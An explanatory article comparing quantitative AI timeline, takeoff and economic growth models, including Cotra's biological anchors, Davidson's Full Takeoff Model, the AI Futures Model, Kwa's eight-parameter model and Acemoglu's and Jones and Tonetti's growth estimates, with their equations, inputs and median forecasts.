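# Running AI timeline, takeoff and growth models on the same inputs

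## What the models forecast and why their answers differ

Quantitative models of AI progress use equations to turn assumptions about chips, spending, algorithms and research effort into a forecast. Researchers have built three kinds. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a milestone, such as the ability to do all of a company's programming. A takeoff model estimates how fast capability will grow once AI contributes to AI research. A growth model, which comes from economics, estimates how the production of goods and services will change as AI takes over tasks that people now do.

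Some models cover more than one of these questions. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model forecasts both a date and a speed. GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, models how AI affects the wider economy and how those effects feed back into AI progress.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, points out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects little change in the labour market before 2045 could both be right.

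### The basic quantities

Most of these models start from *compute*, the computing work that goes into training, running or experimenting with AI systems. Modellers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A cluster of chips that performs 10^18 FLOP a second takes about 116 days to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

Compute figures are so large that forecasters usually compare them in *orders of magnitude* (OOM), or factors of ten. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is a rise of 2 OOM. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has compute growing by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, or about 0.4 OOM a year. It is a research note by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

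*Software progress* is the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance. Kwa estimates it at 5 times a year as of January 2026, so a result that took 10^25 FLOP one January would take 2 × 10^24 the next. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from software since some base year. With compute growing 2.6 times a year and software 5 times, effective compute grows 13 times a year, or 1.1 OOM. Software accounts for more than half of the 1.1 OOM.

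A timeline model also needs a *training requirement*, the effective compute that a modeller thinks it takes to train AI that reaches the milestone. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, a requirement 5.5 OOM above today's largest training run would be met in five years, and one 8.8 OOM above it in eight. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the requirement by comparison with biology, mainly the human brain. No single comparison was decisive, so she spread her probability over several. According to Epoch AI's explainer of her work, she reserved 10% for the chance that all the resulting estimates are much too low.

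AI will automate some tasks before others, so later models include an *automation function*, a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Davidson's model and GATE both base this curve on a chosen gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the effective compute needed to automate all of them. If the gap is 4 OOM and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, going from 20% to 100% takes four years.

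The effect of automating a given share of tasks depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. Suppose a project consists of two equally important kinds of work, coding and running experiments, and AI multiplies the coding a hundredfold but leaves the experiments unchanged. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is 1, but does not rise if it is zero, because the experiments then limit output. Kwa's model has zero substitution between research tasks but lets people move to tasks AI cannot yet do. Effective research labour therefore doubles when AI does half of the tasks and rises a hundredfold when it does 99% of them.

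The tendency economists call *ideas getting harder to find* works against all this, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. If the research effort needed rises with the square root of software efficiency, then after a hundredfold gain in efficiency a company needs ten times as much effort to keep its software improving at the same yearly percentage. Once AI does the research, whether progress speeds up or fizzles out depends largely on whether AI adds research effort faster than the effort needed grows.

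### The headline forecasts

Modellers rarely know any of these quantities exactly, so they give each one a range. A computer draws a random value from every range, runs the model, and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo sampling. The result is a spread of dates, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

The median forecasts have changed a lot in six years. The table's figures for Cotra, Davidson and GATE come from a survey of earlier methods in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

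| Model | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | about 2040 |
| GATE, median parameters | 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, Eli Lifland's parameters | December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2030 |
| Kwa's simplified model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | 2032 |
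| AI Futures Model, filtered on new evidence | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |

The forecasts in the table span about 23 years, but they are for different events. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would rather keep than its human researchers. The forecasts also use data from different years. Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected in 2023, and his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when users enter the newer figures.

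The bottom row uses only the model runs that match a recent estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI progress. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. They kept the model's existing parameter ranges and discarded every run that did not show such a speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

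That date deserves some caution because, even with the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The new median therefore comes from a small fraction of the original runs, whose parameters may be unusual in other ways too. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than the November figure alone. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research skill gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters.

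### Inputs and structure

An input is a number or time series that a modeller feeds into a model, such as the yearly growth of compute. A model's structure is the set of equations that specify which quantities affect which others, and how.

For example, suppose the training requirement is 6 OOM above today's effective compute. A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow 1 OOM a year gets an answer of six years, and one who expects 0.75 OOM a year gets eight. These two disagree only about an input, so they would get the same answer if they used the same growth rate. A third forecaster also puts today's growth at 1 OOM a year but uses equations that let AI speed up AI research, so growth doubles to 2 OOM a year after the first 3 OOM and the answer is four and a half years. Better data on today's growth wouldn't close the gap between this forecast and the six-year one, because they differ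 only in the equation for AI's effect on research.

The published models differ in whether they include AI's contribution to software progress. Cotra's model leaves it out. Davidson's model and GATE use her general method for setting the training requirement but add the feedback from automated research, which brings the forecast date forward.

Measurement can settle disputes about inputs, at least in principle. For example, researchers can check whether compute grows 2.6 times a year by counting chips, spending and training runs. Other inputs, such as algorithmic progress, are harder to measure. Kwa lists measuring algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind AI timelines, along with the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real work.

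Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations in the AI Futures Model, so their forecasts from it differ only because their inputs do. For the period after AI has automated coding, the AI Futures Project attributes the gap between their forecasts mainly to how fast they expect AI to gain "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3 on the model's scale. Lifland had just narrowed the gap by raising his from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of research taste by the group P-Zero Research.

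Evidence can settle a dispute about model structure only if the rival structures predict different results. If AI speeds up research, progress should outpace growth in compute and staff, and by a wider margin as AI takes on more of the work. Otherwise, progress should keep pace with them. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of this kind, and it counts against models in which AI does not speed up research at all.

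METR's figure is much less informative about what happens afterwards. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this objection to the November forecast. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work is one more milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People with longer timelines often dispute this step because they expect outside obstacles, such as slow data collection in fields other than AI, to delay it. Both views are compatible with fast progress inside an AI company, so METR's figure cannot show which is right. Data on how quickly gains in AI research carry over to other fields would be more relevant.

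Tadepalli also argues that growth in experimental compute is a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, some of the apparent feedback from AI is really the effect of compute growing faster than usual. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need to know the company's experimental compute before and after the speed-up, as well as the size of the speed-up.

Some parameters act as both input and structure. The original AI Futures Model set its training requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Users can enter its value, but it also determines the shape of the curve, and according to METR, changing it alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time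 horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well, and he left time horizon out of his model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead came to share some of this worry about their AI Futures Model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of software engineers, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. This is mildly reassuring, though less than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters each time. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

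### Model output and overall view

A model's median often differs from its author's own forecast, because the author also considers things the model leaves out. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but his overall view was mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and also because a shortage of training data might slow progress in a way the equations did not capture. His experience with his group's previous model supported allowing for mistakes. That model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when he said 2030, and he later judged 2030 the better forecast.

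Such corrections can move different outputs of one model in opposite directions. Lifland lengthened his timeline but shortened his takeoff. The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence (far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) in under three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

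Brendan Halstead made a different kind of adjustment, lowering the model's probabilities because he found them too confident. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, the model with his parameters gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these figures to 60% and 80%.

Comparing one model's raw output with another author's overall view therefore mixes differences between the models with differences in personal judgement. A comparison should use raw output on both sides and record the adjustments separately. It should also note what each forecast assumes about policy. Before August 2026, some AI Futures authors assumed that no government would step in to slow AI down, while their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. Since then, all their forecasts have been conditional on AI development going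 as fast as is technically feasible.

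## How the timeline and takeoff models work

All five models in this section forecast the year when the largest training run's effective compute first meets the training requirement for a milestone. In the two simplest models, available compute follows past trends regardless of what AI can do. In the other three, AI does some of the research, which speeds up the improvements that make later AI cheaper to train.

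### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained anything close to one, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. That amount depends on what counts as producing a brain, so she used six interpretations, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Their medians range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

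| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network with a brain's processing power, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 35%, shared with long horizon |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
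| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 35%, shared with short horizon |
| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the chance that every anchor is much too low.

The "horizon" in the three neural network anchors is the amount of experience an AI needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. They can tell almost at once if the AI is predicting the next word of a text, but it might take a year if the AI is running a research project.

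Cotra converted a horizon into a training requirement by first estimating that a brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second and that an AI using 2020 algorithms would need ten times as much. A neural network with that much processing power would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She used measured relationships between network size and data to estimate that training would take about 10^13 examples. Multiplying the FLOP per second by the number of examples gives 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. At the upper figure, training with a nine-hour horizon requires about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it can lie anywhere in a range of 9 OOM.

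The other half of the model is the supply of compute, which follows three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of compute halves every two and a half years and levels off after a fall of 6 OOM.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches about $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

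Until the limits take effect, the three trends together raise effective compute by about 0.4 OOM a year. At that rate, covering the 5 OOM between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians takes about 13 years.

For each year, the model gives the probability that someone can afford the required training run. The probability was about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the early probabilities were too high because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and the late ones too low because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

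### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI kept Cotra's design in its Direct Approach but based the training requirement on the performance of existing AI systems. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed using scaling laws to put an upper limit on the requirement. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts an AI system's error from its size and its training data. The forecasting model that Epoch AI built on this method uses a law from 2022:

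L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the average error when a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. (Kwa's equations, further on, use some of the same letters for other things.)

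The difference between L and E measures how far the AI's text departs from human text. As it shrinks, a judge has to read more of a text to tell whether an AI or a human wrote it. Epoch AI's researchers reasoned that if experts could not distinguish an AI's scientific work from a human's, the AI would probably be transformative. The forecaster therefore chooses how many tokens an expert should need to read before spotting the AI. The default range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600.

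Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as many tokens as a perfect statistical judge to detect an AI, so an AI only has to fool the perfect judge for about 105 tokens to fool experts for 5,600. This multiplier is the most subjective number in the model. It came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and the central 70% of its distribution runs from about 10 to 290.

The method gives an upper limit on the compute needed to automate human reasoning, because imitating people word by word may not be the approach that needs the least compute. To turn the limit into an estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement 7 orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP becomes 5 orders of magnitude above it.

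Transformative AI arrives in a simulation when

algorithmic gain × dollars spent × FLOP per dollar > training requirement.

In 2023, $61 million bought about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency then each follow their own trend. The central estimate for algorithmic progress is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, based on image recognition. Epoch AI multiplies this by another uncertain number because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower.

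The trends have ceilings here too. The model limits spending on one training run to a ceiling somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The ceiling slows growth gradually, so modeled spending is at 63% of the ceiling when the trend line reaches it, and moves closer to it after that.

With the inputs that Epoch AI revised in October 2023, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, but its 90th percentile is 2084. The long tail comes largely from the limits on spending and algorithmic progress. If a simulation has not met the requirement by the time both limits are reached, effective compute grows slowly from then on. AI that could do half of the research would help in those simulations, but the Direct Approach has no equation for it.

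### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses Cotra's distribution for the training requirement but has AI automate tasks gradually. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could readily take over all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that a business could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if it made this a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

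The length of takeoff depends on how far effective compute has to rise and how fast it rises. Davidson's best guess for the distance is 4 OOM, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible. He had only weak evidence to go on:

- GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of this size would take AI from 20% to 100% of tasks, which makes the gap about 5 OOM.
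- The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people suggests about 2 OOM. This comparison ignores the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than others, which would let a fairly limited AI automate many of them and so widen the gap.
- If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from quick feedback but needs months of experience per example for the rest, the gap is more than 5 OOM.

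The growth rate of effective compute for the largest training run is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and spending on the run. Cotra extrapolates all three. Davidson calculates the first two from research effort, using a relationship from growth economics. In his model, each time cumulative research spending doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times and software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times.

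In Davidson's model, spending changes once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, because investors then "wake up" to what AI is worth. After that, inputs to hardware research grow by about 17% a year and inputs to software research by 25%. Each year, developers also triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, until that share reaches a limit.

AI's own contribution is modelled through production functions, equations that calculate output from inputs such as labour and machinery. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that the ease of replacing one input with another doesn't depend on the quantities used.

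If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but this has diminishing returns because the tasks that still need people limit total output. With Davidson's best guess for substitution between tasks, the two effects together multiply output by at most 1/(1−x)^3. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64.

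Some tasks need equipment, so neither people nor AI can do them by thinking alone. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments is the equivalent of equipment.

In each time step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do. This share affects how much research gets done and how much the economy produces. Research makes software and chips more efficient, and a larger economy spends more on chips. These changes increase the effective compute in the next step.

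Economic growth therefore raises AI spending, but Davidson sets the growth rates after the wake-up as inputs. *GATE* (2025) instead has a benevolent planner choose how much to invest.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work, but the feedback shortens it to about 5. Over the full range of inputs, the median is 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. One reason the median is below the best guess is that a low training requirement rules out a large gap, which brings the median gap down to 3.3 OOM. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would already be speeding up its own development when takeoff starts.

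Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can enter their own values, and reports results from 10,000 samples. Published medians for the arrival of AGI vary with the run. Davidson's summary gives 2043, ten years earlier than the Cotra figure he compares it with, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. The AI Futures Project's survey of earlier methods gives 2040. For comparisons with other models, it is therefore better to rerun this one than to copy a median from a summary.

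Davidson's model, like Cotra's, has no separate input for training data, and it leaves out delays between developing an AI and putting it to work. Cotra and Davidson also both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, according to a 2025 assessment by John Crox described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company in more detail and leaves out the wider economy. Its developers supply yearly figures for the company's compute and human staff, and split the compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the simulation into three stages, although the same equations apply throughout.

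The first stage ends with the automated coder. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. People and AI divide the tasks in the most productive way. The tasks substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of about one third. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour makes the work only about ten times faster.

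Researchers use code mainly to run experiments, and experiments need compute. The model therefore combines coding labour with experiment compute, which the group's earlier AI 2027 model left out. The elasticity of substitution between the two is just under 0.9, so neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. As AI takes over more coding, a shortage of experiment compute increasingly holds research back.

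The second stage is about research taste. The developers assume that one researcher in a thousand has taste at least 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. AI's taste rises by a set number of human standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. Because AI replaces the weakest researchers first, the company's average taste rises slowly, then faster. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human's.

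Thomas Kwa has questioned how far this scale extends. The developers' assumptions imply that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas about 50 times as good, and Kwa says he has no idea whether that is possible. The developers replied that their model includes an upper limit on taste, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supports the scale within the human range. A survey of human researchers provides little evidence about an AI far above all of them, and the third stage depends on such AIs.

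In the third stage AI does all of the research. The company's research effort is its experiment output multiplied by its taste, and software progress follows the equation

growth rate of software = research effort / S^β

where S is software efficiency and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that compute and coding stay constant, and that taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. Research effort then rises in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of software in proportion to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters it happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took 20% longer than the last, so going further depended on adding compute.

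All of this requires an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. In the original version, the developers estimated how METR's time horizon had grown with effective compute, extended the trend, and found the effective compute at which the time horizon would reach a chosen threshold. Lifland's threshold was about 125 years of human work. Kwa called this "complete overkill" for estimating when coding stops being the main obstacle to research. One commenter defended it as allowing for the tacit knowledge that real projects need but benchmark tasks leave out.

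Time horizon has no other role in the model, and the developers have noted that biological anchors could supply the same number. When they added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives in August 2026, they gave uplift the most weight. A simplified version of the uplift method takes three inputs, which are the present uplift, the doubling time of its excess over 1, and the uplift required for the automated coder. Kokotajlo used 2, five months and 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is about four and a quarter doublings and takes 21 months. In the full model, today's uplift and its growth rate determine the automation curve, and the requirement for the automated coder follows from that curve.

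The same revision accounted for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand. His own model for METR has eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

The first equation gives the speed of software progress and the second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do.

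| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency; S′ is its rate of increase | Rising by a factor of 5 a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute; CS is effective compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
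| α and ζ | How strongly research output responds to labour and to compute | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12% to 35% of it |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 and v |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | None needed |

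The term L/(1−f) is effective labour, because a staff of L only has to cover the share 1−f of the work that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough that they never delay the rest.

Labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the CES case with an elasticity of 1, so a given percentage increase in one input has the same percentage effect on output whatever the level of either input. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, automating half of the tasks raises research output by 15%, and automating 99% of them multiplies it by 2.5. One year's growth in compute nearly doubles research output, so compute accounts for much of the early acceleration in this model. Kwa found that β and v affected his dates most, and that the relative importance of labour and compute had little effect.

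The last factor, S^(1−β), accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, which is research output divided by S^β, as in the AI Futures Model. If the research output needed for steady growth rises with the square root of efficiency, β is 0.5.

In the second equation, AI does half of the tasks when effective compute equals E. Raising the share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's range of v. The curve then flattens, because each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the tasks that remain. Going from 20% to 99% takes between about 4 and 11 OOM of effective compute. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOM from 20% to 100% is at the low end of this range, though his figure covers all cognitive work and Kwa's covers only AI research.

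The two equations also show whether AI's contribution can make software progress accelerate without more compute or staff. When most tasks are automated, effective labour rises roughly in proportion to S^v, so software's growth rate is proportional to S^(vα−β) and increases only if vα is greater than β. This never happens within Kwa's ranges, where vα is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Automation slows the decline in software's growth rate, but any lasting acceleration has to come from growth in compute and staff.

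### What the other models add or remove

Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach amount to a much simpler version of Kwa's equations. In both, S grows at a fixed rate until it nears a ceiling, regardless of L, C and f. A single threshold replaces the automation curve, and transformative AI arrives when CS reaches it. Cotra bases the threshold on the brain, while Epoch AI bases it on scaling laws.

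Davidson keeps the automation curve but lets it reach 100%. He also calculates C, which Kwa enters as a time series. In Davidson's model, AI improves hardware research and enlarges the economy, so compute becomes cheaper and spending on it rises. His production functions allow some substitution between tasks, so extra AI labour on automated tasks adds to output, whereas in Kwa's model it adds nothing.

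In the AI Futures Model, C and L are time series, as in Kwa's model, but the developers multiply research output by taste, so software progress can accelerate with no growth in compute. The condition for acceleration has the same form in both models, with m in place of vα. The disagreement about a software-driven takeoff is therefore largely about whether taste is a separate skill that keeps improving after AI has taken over coding. Kwa thinks early research taste is continuous with the planning that coding involves, and he leaves later taste out. He accepts that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient, and he offers the model only as a forecast of dates.

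Modelling full automation requires different equations from Kwa's. As f approaches 1, L/(1−f) grows without limit, and in a Cobb-Douglas function unlimited labour means unlimited research output. Kwa avoids this problem by never letting f reach 1. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve approaches 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute, and the CES function then limits research output according to the compute available for experiments. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the alternative is to assume that some research tasks will always need people, which he describes as deliberately conservative.

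Kwa's Cobb-Douglas assumption, by contrast, makes the forecast earlier. Lifland objected that it implies infinite progress from infinite compute, even with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he forecasts, which is too little for the choice of function to matter much. That defence is weaker for the fastest simulations, where the ratio changes most.

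The table below compares the five models. The parameter counts for the last two come from Kwa. The Direct Approach has 12 parameters if the scaling law and the trend in chip performance count as one each.

| Model | AI speeds up software research | AI speeds up hardware research | AI enlarges the economy, which raises AI spending | Investment | Full automation possible | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
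| Cotra's biological anchors | No | No | No | Fixed trend with a ceiling | No task shares, only a threshold for transformative AI | Six requirement distributions with weights, and three trends with ceilings |
| Direct Approach | No | No | No | Fixed trend with a ceiling that follows world output | No task shares, only a threshold for transformative AI | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly computed: preset growth rates plus the effect of economic growth | Yes | Separate sets for three production functions, plus research returns and spending |
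| AI Futures Model | Yes, through coding and research taste | No | No | Fixed: compute is a time series | Yes | 33 |
| Kwa's model | Yes, through the share of tasks automated | No | No | Fixed: compute is a time series | No, the share only approaches 100% | 8 |

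## How the growth models work, and what they say at equal automation

Growth models give widely different estimates of how much automation will raise economic output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years with arguments for "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30% a year and doubles in under three years. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year.

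Part of this gap exists because the two sides expect different amounts of automation. With the same share of automated tasks in every model, the remaining gap comes from how each model turns automation into output.

### Acemoglu's task formula

The simplest of the growth models is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) derives this formula from Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in separate parts of an economy add up. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods for 0.2% less. The formula sums the cost reductions across all affected tasks, weighting each by the task's economic value.

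Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier studies. One study's ratings of occupations implied that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another, on computer vision, suggested that automating about 23% of those would be profitable within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. In two experiments, on professional writing and customer support, AI cut labour costs by an average of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a typical task, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%.

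Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. GDP would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity attracts investment. Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he assumes a smaller saving on harder tasks, his estimate falls to 0.53%.

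Other economists have used the same approach with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer studies and treats a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could do 45% of the activities therefore counts as unexposed, so the choice of threshold can affect the estimate as much as the data does.

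The formula compares conditions before and after adoption but does not model what happens in between or later. A forecaster who expects AI to become cheaper or spread to more tasks has to change the inputs by hand.

### Weak links

In a second group of models, automation continues but the remaining human tasks constrain output. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published one in 2019 in which machines take over tasks along a preset path. Growth can explode if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks that still need people may limit output, however productive the machines become.

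Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, add data and a feedback loop to this approach. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves substitute poorly for each other. In its simplest form, output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative. A task performed in unlimited quantity then adds zero to the sum, and the other tasks alone determine output.

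Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise output by only 18%.

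The second result depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti defend 0.3 with estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour, which in their model put an upper limit on σ. One survey of such estimates gives 0.3, while recent studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. That is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.3.

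#### When the gains arrive

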